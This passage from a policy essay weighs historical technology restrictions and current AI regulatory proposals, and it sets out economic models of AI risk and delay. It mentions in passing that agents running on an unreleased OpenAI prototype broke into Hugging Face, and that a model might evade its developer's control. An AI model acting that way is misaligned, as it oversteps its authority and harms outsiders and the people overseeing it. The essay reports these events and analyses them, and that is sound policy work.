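The microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall call the result a remarkable success. They think the fears at Asilomar now look greatly overstated, and the NIH relaxed the guidelines as experience accumulated. The technology went on to produce human insulin, vaccines and much else. Yi is less admiring. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and scientists at the University of California, San Francisco broke the new rules in the race to clone the insulin gene. Scientists had kept to a pause of some months fairly well when little money was at stake, but keeping to the rules got harder once a company could get rich by being first.

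Research on pathogens has faced longer and stricter limits. In January 2012, scientists studying how the H5N1 bird flu virus might spread between mammals voluntarily paused their work. They planned to stop for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. From 2014 to 2017, the US government paused its funding for some gain-of-function research, which alters a germ in ways that can make it more dangerous. In May 2025, President Trump signed an order to end federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research, and the policy implementing it came in July 2026.

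The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines forbidden research by its outcomes. It bars federal funding for work that has a substantial risk of, for example, making a germ spread more easily or resist a vaccine, if this could seriously harm society. The ban also covers creating mirror organisms, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. Borderline projects go to an independent review body before they receive any money. If an experiment unexpectedly turns out to be forbidden, the scientist must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. A laboratory that fails to recognise and report such a result can lose its federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

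This policy restricts research to prevent harm that has not yet happened, and it comes from the same administration that rejects any duty to slow AI. Its stated reason is that the risks of some research outweigh the benefits, so nobody should do it "domestically or abroad in any circumstance". An AI safety campaigner could make much the same argument. The American Society for Microbiology said that the policy's categories are too broad and that shutting down such work would make the country worse at responding to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

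But the policy has two gaps as a model for AI. It works by withholding public money, as the recombinant DNA guidelines did, and the leading AI companies don't need research grants. According to a footnote, stopping all American work of this kind, including privately funded work, would require a new law. The policy also mostly exempts research done purely on computers, even when the aim is to design new biological agents. A White House group will only "monitor" developments where biology and AI overlap.

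### Embryos and sonic booms

Restrictions on human germline editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants would inherit, mostly apply to use. Many countries forbid doctors to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but some of them, including Britain, license laboratory work on embryos that will not be implanted. In the United States, Congress used its annual spending bills from 2015 to bar the FDA from considering applications for pregnancies with edited embryos. The reasons were safety, since later generations could inherit a mistake, and moral objections to choosing children's traits. The restrictions have held up well so far, with one known exception. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for it. But the bans have faced little commercial pressure, because few parents have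 a medical need for editing that embryo screening would not meet.

The ban on supersonic flight is also a rule about use, and a cruder one. In 1964 the FAA had aircraft make eight sonic booms a day over Oklahoma City for six months to find out whether residents would get used to them. The share who said they could live with the booms fell from 91% to 73%, and the agency received more than 5,000 claims for damage, according to Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?*. Congress stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner in 1971. Two years later the FAA banned civil aircraft from exceeding the speed of sound over the United States without special permission, which it gave for research and testing.

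The FAA restricted supersonic flight over land because of the noise. *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that in 1973 researchers could not say how much sonic boom was acceptable, or control it reliably, so the rule limited speed instead. The FAA expected then that quieter supersonic flight might become possible. It now proposes to limit the pressure of the boom at the ground to 0.11 pounds per square foot, about a twentieth of what Concorde produced.

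Reversing a ban also takes time. National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* notes that Trump's order of June 2025 told the FAA to repeal the rule by 3 December of that year. The agency did not publish its proposal until July 2026, and it had still not lifted the ban that November. By then the ban, a temporary substitute for a measurement nobody could make, had lasted 53 years. This is a bit worrying for proposals to regulate AI by some easily measured quantity, such as the compute used in training.

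### Electricity, computers and the internet

The best evidence for the objection comes from technologies that have uses in almost every field. Inventors did not need a licence to develop better dynamos. Local authorities and insurers wrote rules for wiring after buildings burned down, and American states later controlled what electricity companies could charge, but none of this limited research on electricity. Computers and ordinary software never needed government approval before sale. The American government paid for much of the internet's early development, though it kept most commercial traffic off its main research network until the early 1990s.

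In his book *The Coming Wave*, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, asks "Have We Ever Said No?" and concludes from such history that for general-purpose technologies "proliferation is the default". *Efficacy of AI Activism* quotes these words, then gives examples of protest movements that did stop something.

Encryption shows what can happen when a government tries to restrict a technology of this kind. In 1954 the United States classed cryptography as a munition, which made it a crime to export it without approval. The rule also applied to research, because publishing a paper or teaching a foreign student could count as an export. It worked tolerably while only armies and spies wanted strong codes. By the early 1990s banks and online shops needed them too, American software companies had to sell weakened versions overseas, and a programmer named Phil Zimmermann had put a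 strong encryption program on the internet for free.

The Clinton administration then tried a compromise called the Clipper Chip, which would encrypt calls and messages but let the police decrypt them with a court order. Civil liberties groups, technology companies and scientists all opposed it, and the administration abandoned it in 1996. That year a federal court in California sided with Daniel Bernstein, a student whom the State Department had told to register as an arms dealer before publishing his code. The court held that source code is speech protected by the Constitution. By 2000 the government had lifted most of its restrictions on commercial and open-source encryption, as *Restricting dangerous research* recounts.

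The encryption controls failed partly because anyone in the world could copy the software for free. Published AI methods and open-weight models can be copied in the same way, but the hardware for training a frontier model can't. The failure is therefore a good argument against trying to control a model once its weights are public, but a poor one against regulating the companies that train it. The Bernstein ruling could still make a law against publishing AI research harder to defend, although it came from a single district court and the Supreme Court has never decided the question.

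### The two collections of restraint

To know what governments usually do, we would need a count of cases rather than a few well-known stories. The nearest things to a count are two collections of technologies that people might have pursued but didn't.

Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, compiled the larger collection. It lists about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, though he calls it preliminary and says that many entries need much more investigation. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the law site Verfassungsblog, he summarises the collection and argues that it should make people less pessimistic about restraint in AI.

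However, most of the essay's examples do not bear on the premise. Maas sorts the long delays by cause, and only one of his six causes is government policy towards a technology, as when Japan's Tokugawa rulers restricted firearms for 250 years. Weavers could have had the flying shuttle thousands of years before 1733, but apparently nobody thought of it. English investors avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. In Maas's account, electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century because buyers found petrol cars more masculine. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, since petrol cars could also go much further.

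Nearly all his cases of deliberate abandonment were government projects or depended on government money. They include nuclear-powered aircraft, a ring of half a billion copper needles in orbit, and a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. A government that cancels its own bomb project may well be acting out of caution, but it isn't restricting what private companies can build.

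Maas also looked only for cases of restraint and did not count the technologies that went ahead. If the world had seen 300 dangerous new technologies, 160 cases of restraint would refute the premise that governments seldom interfere, even if governments were responsible for only half of them. If it had seen 50,000, the same 160 would support the premise. Maas argues that cases of restraint are easier to miss, because people remember weapons that were built better than those that never were. He is probably right, and the true number may be well above 160, but it can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many technologies went ahead.

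AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* sets a stricter test. A case qualifies only if someone could have expected substantial value from a technology and held back out of concern for harm to others. This should exclude technologies that simply weren't worth pursuing. But the researchers also find their cases by looking for restraint, through brainstorming and asking around. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, last updated in October 2023, lists only three cases they had investigated and eleven they thought plausible but had not investigated.

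The three are nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine challenge trials. In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. AI Impacts estimates, extremely roughly, that not using such trials during the COVID-19 pandemic caused between 100,000 and a million deaths and trillions of dollars in losses. The trials were blocked by the ethics boards that American law has required for research on people since 1974, so this is a case of government restricting valuable research. Geoengineering, or deliberately cooling the planet, is a weaker example. AI Impacts values it at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, but Heninger notes that no explicit law forbids it and that opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even experiments. Everyone would also share the benefit of a cooler planet, so no company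 was giving up those trillions.

Profit matters in the American cases as well. Economists doubted that the supersonic airliner would pay for itself, and only two airlines, both state-owned at the time, flew Concorde. A technology that loses money is easy to give up. But medicines and airliners are very profitable, and governments have controlled both for most of a century.

The list of freely growing technologies has a selection problem too. People call a technology general-purpose only after it has spread everywhere, so the list can't include one that a government stifled at the start. In the 1950s many people expected nuclear power to transform nearly every industry. If it had, it would now be on the list, and the list would support the lesson about proliferation less clearly.

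### How much of the premise survives

A narrower version of the premise is true. Governments seldom restrict research on a civilian technology or the building of it, though they routinely require safety approval before sale and often restrict use. The clearest exceptions are reactors and dangerous pathogens, and recombinant DNA is a milder one. In all three cases, people feared harm that would be very large or irreversible. Heninger makes a similar distinction. He grants that governments leave most technologies alone, but argues that most technologies are not frightening and that the frightening ones are often banned or heavily regulated.

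The cases also suggest that governments tend to step in at the earliest stage at which a technology can hurt outsiders. A new compound in a chemist's flask cannot poison the public, so control of medicines begins when somebody proposes to give them to people. Nobody on the ground hears a sonic boom until the aircraft flies, so the rules apply to flight. A reactor can contaminate the land around it as soon as it starts up, and a virus can escape from the laboratory that made it, so the rules for these begin earlier. Electricity also fits the pattern rather well, since a dynamo does little harm to outsiders until somebody wires it to a house. Encryption doesn't fit, because the government was protecting its own ability to read other people's messages.

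Until recently, AI development, like a chemist's experiment in a flask, seemed unlikely to harm outsiders. The break-in at Hugging Face changed that, because it harmed outsiders during development. If governments treated AI as they have treated other technologies, they would therefore have some reason to start by regulating development.

Opponents can fairly reply that governments usually wait for a disaster before they act. The drug law of 1938 followed more than 100 deaths, while nobody died at Hugging Face. Recombinant DNA is the best-known case of scientists and officials restricting research before any accident, and the fear behind it turned out to be exaggerated. But the restriction was easy to correct, and the NIH loosened its guidelines as the evidence came in. If the fear had been right and nobody had acted on it, changing the rules later would not have helped much.

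Frontier AI is closer to reactors and pathogens in its possible harms but to electricity in its economics, so it doesn't fit neatly in either group. Maas acknowledges that past restraint was easier where development was long and uncertain, yielded nothing profitable along the way, and was controlled by a single institution. Several AI companies compete, and they sell something useful at nearly every step. An article in National Law Review adds that AI is a foundation for progress in other fields, so a badly designed rule would slow those fields too. Other fields did not depend on the supersonic airliner in this way.

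People also disagree about whether AI has the kind of physical bottleneck that made nuclear controls workable. The LessWrong essay *Restricting dangerous research* says it doesn't, since a company can rent the computing power it needs. Heninger says it does, because leading models need costly and traceable hardware, and at several stages of the supply chain only one or a few companies can do the cutting-edge work. Heninger's argument is stronger for frontier models at present, but the LessWrong essay may well be right about last year's capabilities, which cost much less to reproduce.

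A legal limit on how capable a model companies may train would therefore be new. None of the American cases involved a government limiting the development of a technology that had so many peaceful uses and was already making money for private companies. A duty to test models, contain them and report accidents during development would be far less novel, because it would resemble the rules for drug trials and pathogen laboratories.

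In any case, a restriction's novelty probably should not count for much against it. Every restriction in the table was unprecedented once, including the drug law of 1938. Custom does carry some weight, because investors plan around it and because a long-standing practice may reflect experience that nobody has written down. But governments never had to decide whether to accept catastrophic risks from electric motors, because there were none. Their inaction over harmless technologies is no guide to what they should do about a dangerous one. Treating AI like earlier technologies, as Speaker Johnson wishes, could as easily lead to an FDA for AI as to no regulation.

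The more serious conservative argument depends little on precedent. The Heritage Foundation (2026) urges lawmakers not to act first and ask questions later, citing a "long history of well-meaning but misguided tech policies". If that history is long, governments can't have been leaving technology alone. Heritage is complaining that they interfere badly, which is a claim about results that evidence could support. Supporters of AI regulation should be much more troubled by the speed limit that stayed in place decades after the reason for it was gone, or the vaccine trials that nobody ran in 2020, than by the fact that Congress never licensed the dynamo.

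## Which AI rules would slow progress and which would not

The objection from precedent also rests on the assumption that regulating AI development means restricting technical progress. Some proposed rules clearly would restrict it, but others would mostly require a company to document what it already does and report it to an official. The table lists seven kinds of rule, starting with those likely to slow AI capabilities least.

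| Measure | What the developer must do | Stage | How delay arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish safety plans and test results, report accidents | Mostly at or after release | Staff time |
| Outside audit | Let independent evaluators examine models and safeguards | Throughout, or at intervals | Staff time, and repairs the auditors call for |
| Testing with power to block | Submit a model to tests and hold it back if it fails | Before release | Waiting for results, then fixing or shelving the model |
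| Rules on internal use | Isolate, monitor or get clearance for a new model | Before staff put it to work | Researchers get the new model later |
| Waiting period | Keep a new model out of AI research for a fixed time | After training | Researchers rely on older models |
| Compute limit | Keep training below a set amount of compute | Before and during training | The developer has to find improvements elsewhere |
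| Ban | Not build the forbidden system | Before training | The work has to stop |

The order is approximate. A regulator that took a year over every test would slow companies more than a generous compute limit would.

### Disclosure and audits

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model they release. They must also tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but the law doesn't let any official hold a model back.

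New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition of amendments that removed this prohibition and made the rest much more like SB 53. The amended act is due to take effect in January 2027.

Neither law requires a developer to wait, and some staff can write the reports while others train the next model. The laws may also do little for safety. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and has a separate policy of its own. He also doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game.

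The White House accord of 29 September 2026 adds outside audits, but it has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed that companies should have four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor and a committee of independent directors. Hindustan Times reported that the heads of Microsoft and several other technology companies attended the White House meeting but did not sign. The accord also names no government auditor and no common method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose an auditor that suits it.

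An audit delays development only if the auditors find a fault that the company has to fix before it can continue.

### Power to block a release

The European Union's AI Act goes somewhat further. Since August 2025 it has imposed duties on developers of new general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations does. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, guard against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers who don't comply, and it can order them to restrict or withdraw a model. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, and the Act largely does not regulate models that a company keeps for its own research.

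The main bill in the US Congress with a blocking power is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would let the government halt deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. It would also set standards for the outside evaluators who assess them.

Anthropic has circulated a weaker draft, which Politico published on 16 October. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The Commerce Department would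 also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal department or officer could suspend a model.

*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes how hard it would be to block a model under the draft bill. The judge would not have to defer to the department or the outside evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model might do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from not blocking it.

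The government can already do more than this. In June, export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. The draft would also override state laws such as SB 53 and RAISE, and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. An AI safety law could therefore leave developers with fewer restrictions than they have now.

The risk that a president would misuse them is a respectable reason to limit officials' powers over AI companies. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, thinks Anthropic's leaked draft bill is weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly in its emergency powers and in how far officials could write new rules. But he allows that even someone who took safety seriously might weaken those powers if they expected a president to use them against a company he disliked (thezvi, *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable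 and Troubling*). After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company would revise the wording on state laws.

Even strong government power over model releases might not slow progress in capabilities much. The major companies already test their models before releasing them, so a government test that ran at the same time could add little delay. If a model failed, the company would lose sales until it fixed the problem, and so would have less money for compute. But its researchers could keep using the model to build the next one.

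### Rules that reach inside the company

The legislation Amodei outlined on 30 November would cover what happens before release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) bases it on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing.

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes rules that would require a company to assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and the government could block training and internal use as well as release. Evaluators would have roughly the same access to a company's safety practices as its own employees. A rule of this kind would have applied to the OpenAI prototype that attacked Hugging Face. Requiring clearance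 for internal use would delay research while researchers waited for the model, which might take a few days if the company had its isolation and monitoring ready.

Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency so decided, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without any human intervention or understanding. He thinks models can't do this yet but may be able to soon.

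Suppose a company takes 180 days to get from one model to the next, with the newest model helping throughout. A law then bars the company from using each new model in this research for the first 90 days. If all work on the successor stopped during the wait, each generation would take 270 days, which is 50% longer, and the company would produce about 1.35 generations a year instead of about two.

But researchers would keep working with the previous model during the 90-day wait. If they worked at a fraction *s* of the speed they could have reached with the new one, they would lose 90 × (1 − *s*) days. At three-quarters of that speed, they would lose 22.5 days, and the generation would take about an eighth longer.

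METR has found that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If that holds for the company in the example, researchers with no AI help would work at a little over half speed and lose just under 45 days, so the generation would take at most a quarter longer. With the previous model to help them, they should lose less. They would also lose less if the company already held new models back for testing. If it held them for 30 days, the law would add only 60 days to the wait.

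The same wait would matter much more if AI research sped up greatly. If each generation of models took 30 days and nobody could make progress without the newest model, a 90-day wait would stretch that to 120 days, four times as long. This is presumably why Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear chain reaction from running away. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion column that treats the plan as self-serving, reports the comparison and says he would probably allow narrow exceptions for safety and security research.

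Some safety researchers think the wait is far too short. Common Dreams reported that Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, said nothing Amodei proposed would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. A simple calculation supports him, at least on the waiting period. If better models cut the time for a generation from 180 days to 90, and researchers worked at half speed during the wait, a generation would take 135 days, which is still less than before the law.

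The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher about the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted on its own. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations would bring AI to the point where the company could no longer stop it. Six waits of 14 days would postpone that by at most 84 days, and six waits of 90 days by up to 540 days, or about a year and a half, on his generous assumption that nothing useful to the next model happens in the meantime.

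Amodei's last principle, pacing, could cause a much longer delay. A government agency would define levels of capability, set safety and security requirements for each, and block any model that reached a level without meeting its requirements. The agency would not have to show that the model posed an imminent danger. A company with its safety evidence ready would lose almost no time, but if nobody knew how to produce that evidence, the rule would amount to an indefinite pause.

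Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, expect it to fail in the opposite way. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so companies could continue dangerous work with official approval. Their worry seems reasonable while tests are poor. An agency could reject models that lack good evidence of safety, but it would need to stand by that decision when a very large company complained.

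It is also unclear how hard Anthropic will push for any of this. Amodei now wants a federal law to leave states mostly free to go further, while the October draft would have overridden several state laws. Bullock praised the essay but pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic has supported contained none of the measures the essay describes.

### Compute limits and bans

A compute limit would cap the number of operations a company could use to train a model. It would slow progress in capabilities because much of that progress has come from using more compute. Researchers would still make progress by finding ways to get more from the same amount. The limit would restrict careful and careless developers equally. Amodei would rather have an agency block particular models, according to Hot Air.

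The compute figures in existing laws are thresholds, not limits. Under SB 53, a developer may exceed 10²⁶ operations by any amount if it files the required reports. A critic quoted by Hot Air objected that Anthropic's draft bill sets its threshold at 10²⁵, about 1% of the compute used to train today's frontier models. A threshold that low could burden smaller companies with paperwork but would hardly slow the leading ones.

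Of the seven measures, a ban would slow capabilities most. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, at least until scientists broadly agree that the work would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. As a petition, it has no legal effect, and lawmakers would have to decide which training runs to forbid.

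Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar tried to turn a similar demand into law. Their bill, unveiled on 23 September, would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. It would also pause all advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, so developers could not keep working on lesser systems in the meantime. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and courts could dissolve companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

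The ban's reach depends on how it defines superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's official summary, includes systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of domains or tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains. A prosecutor could make a decent case that the best models of 2026 already match people across a broad range of tasks, so under the summary's wording the ban might cover products already on sale.

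The pause could also last a long time. The FAA needed 13 months after Trump's order just to propose a replacement for its rule on supersonic flight, and it already had staff, offices and decades of data. A department that does not exist yet would probably need longer.

The Sanders and Casar bill would restrict progress, as would a tight compute limit, but the laws now in force in California and Europe mostly do not. The progress that a ban would prevent is therefore not a reason to oppose a reporting duty.

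### Whether to regulate use instead

Some opponents would accept strict rules on what people do with AI but none on how companies build it. Jeremy Howard, a computer scientist who co-founded the research and teaching group fast.ai, made the best-known case for this in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a reply to Anderljung and colleagues. He argues that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, because nobody can build one that is useful for everything except crime. A model is also, in his view, only a mathematical function that turns numbers into other numbers, and it affects the world only when someone connects it to something. He therefore concludes that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity".

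He thinks rules on development would be dangerous as well as mistaken. If no general-purpose model can be made safe, a regulator who insists on safety will let the public use only a restricted service, such as a chatbot, while a few companies keep full access to the model. If AI becomes very powerful, those companies could become more powerful than governments, and everyone else would have a strong motive to steal the models or build their own. Licensing would make this worse by keeping newcomers out and giving the licensing board great power, with an obvious risk that the companies would come to control the board.

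Howard would regulate risky applications, such as medical ones, and hold people liable for the harm they do. Anyone who connected AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it and in some cases pass safety checks first. He would also protect the places where an attacker needs physical help. He admits that securing every benchtop DNA printer would be a big job, but argues that it would be smaller and less intrusive than controlling the world's computers. Governments could do all of this whether or not they regulated development.

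Later events have weakened Howard's claim that development is harmless. OpenAI had not released its prototype when agents running on it broke into Hugging Face. Howard could fairly answer that OpenAI was already using the model, because it had connected the model to software that let it act. But then a law on use would have to apply inside the laboratory, before there were any customers, which is much of what supporters of regulation want. Training and use are also harder to separate now, because developers train agents partly by letting them carry out tasks with real software.

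Releasing a model's weights creates a different problem for laws on use, which can punish an attacker but can't recall published weights. Governments also restrict who may make some useful tools. American law requires a licence to manufacture explosives, although most of their users are miners and builders.

Howard also doubted that anyone could enforce limits on training, because volunteers could pool their gaming computers. He cited Folding@Home, a project that uses volunteers' home computers for medical research. At its peak in 2020, it performed roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁷ operations, about the size of today's largest, would take about 13 years. Newer gaming chips would shorten that time, though slow home internet connections would lengthen it. His doubt is therefore not convincing for frontier training runs for now.

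His worry about concentrated power is much harder to answer, though it applies to some measures more than others. A disclosure law reduces the imbalance a little because outsiders learn what a company has. A waiting period would restrict the developer's own use of its newest model and give competitors more time to catch up. Licences could well entrench the leading companies. So could a power to block releases but not internal use, since a company could then use its strongest model for its own business and research and sell everyone else a weaker one.

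## What slowing down costs and who should bear the burden of proof

Some of the proposed rules would delay AI progress, and delay can lead to deaths as well as lost money. If more capable AI would lead to cures for common diseases, a delay would mean deaths that those cures could have prevented. Supporters of regulation think the danger from AI justifies accepting these losses. Nobody can measure that danger, so much of the argument is about which side has to prove its case.

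### Permission or precaution

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, favours what he calls permissionless innovation, meaning that people should be free to try a new technology unless somebody can show that it will do serious harm. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* (2026) describes this approach to AI as one in which government would only enforce existing laws and help industry write voluntary standards.

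The precautionary principle instead puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. In its strict form, nobody may do anything that might endanger the public without first proving that it is safe. Winter and Bullock think this would forbid, for the foreseeable future, any AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution. The European Union uses a milder version, in which officials weigh the drawbacks of regulating against those of not regulating.

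The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strict version of the precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. A regulator who bans a medicine, for example, may kill patients the medicine would have saved. People who find the strict principle helpful are usually looking at only one set of risks. Winter and Bullock give the example of nuclear power. They think cheaper reactors would probably have prevented hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution.

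David Collingridge described a related difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can easily change its course but doesn't know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Thierer's approach risks waiting until that point, while strict precaution risks restricting a technology before anyone knows what harm it will do. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to reverse.

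Permissionless innovation depends on correcting mistakes after they happen, so it loses most of its appeal when a mistake could be irreversible. Sunstein accepts a limited form of precaution against catastrophic and irreversible risks, provided that officials also count the costs of the precaution. Delay does irreversible harm too, because some patients die waiting. But a country can still end a delay that has gone on too long, while nobody would be left to correct a mistake that caused human extinction.

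Some scholars treat extinction as an infinite loss, so even a very small chance of it would outweigh any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that AI might also prevent an extinction, for instance by stopping a pandemic. If there are infinities on both sides, the argument can't show whether to slow down, and the decision again depends on estimates of how large the risks and benefits are.

### How much risk growth is worth

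The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that a society can run an advanced AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption at a rate g and carries a chance δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). The society picks the T that makes expected welfare as large as possible:

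e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Here u(c) is the welfare, or utility, that a person gets from consuming an amount c, with death counted as zero. Running the AI a little longer costs δ × u(c) in expected welfare. It also gains g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of one more unit of consumption. The society should stop when the cost equals the gain, which gives Jones's main formula:

v(c*) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

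The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is usually valued at about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is roughly 6. Jones tries a growth rate g of 10% and a yearly extinction risk δ of 1%, a figure he admits he made up. Then g/δ is 10, and the society should keep going until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

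How long the society should run the AI depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, which economists describe with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, and the society should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much welfare as the one before, and the society should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having taken a 4% risk of extinction.

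With γ at 2, there is also a limit to the welfare that consumption can provide. Given Jones's other numbers, the average American already has six-sevenths of that maximum, so there is little left to gain by taking the risk. And if the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so the society should never switch the AI on, even with γ at 1. Because doubling one guessed number changes the model's answer from 40 years to none, the model is better for understanding the disagreement than for setting policy.

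In Jones's second model, a society either takes a one-time risk of extinction to get the AI or does without it and grows at 2% a year. The table gives the highest risk worth taking in several cases.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

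Longer lives change the result far more than greater wealth does, at least when γ is 2 or 3. This is because a second television adds less than the first, but in the model a second century of life is worth about as much as the first, apart from discounting. People who expect AI only to make them rich should therefore be quite cautious, but those who expect it to cure ageing have a reason to accept large risks.

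Both models leave out the option that matters most here, waiting until the AI is safer. Jones acknowledges this omission. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds pauses, and a 2025 correction to its code showed that some were worthwhile. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, which many people would reject. In a follow-up, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), he found that spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing the risk was justified in most of the cases he tried, even if future generations counted for nothing.

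### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might prove harmful. In the model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If a disaster reveals that the new technology does great harm, some sectors that switched will be unable to switch back. Before a disaster, a sector should switch only if the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss, which is the chance of a disaster times the chance of being stuck times the damage that would follow.

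As time passes without a disaster, people can reasonably become more confident that none is coming. The best plan is therefore to adopt the technology first in the sectors where it could do the least damage, and to speed up later. Without regulation, companies adopt it too fast because they don't pay for all the damage. If officials can't tailor a tax to each sector, they can still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

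In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly if the possible damage is large. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster improvement increases the possible damage. Faster improvement also makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay hardly matters. If these assumptions hold, AI's promise is partly a reason to delay it, though some people cite it as a reason not to.

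The model's advice, though, depends heavily on the assumption that people learn about the danger by waiting, whether or not anybody uses the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows that the advice can reverse if people learn about harm only through use.

Suppose, in Gans's two-period model, that full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period but does damage of 3 if AI is harmful, and that the second period counts 90% as much as the first. Without learning, a government should allow AI only if the chance that it is harmful is below one in three. If a period of full use would reveal whether AI is harmful and everybody could then stop, the government should allow it at any chance up to 49%, because what it learns is worth an early loss. But if nobody can stop after starting, the government should allow full use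 from the beginning only when the chance is below 21%. At a 30% chance, it should start with about three-fifths of full use.

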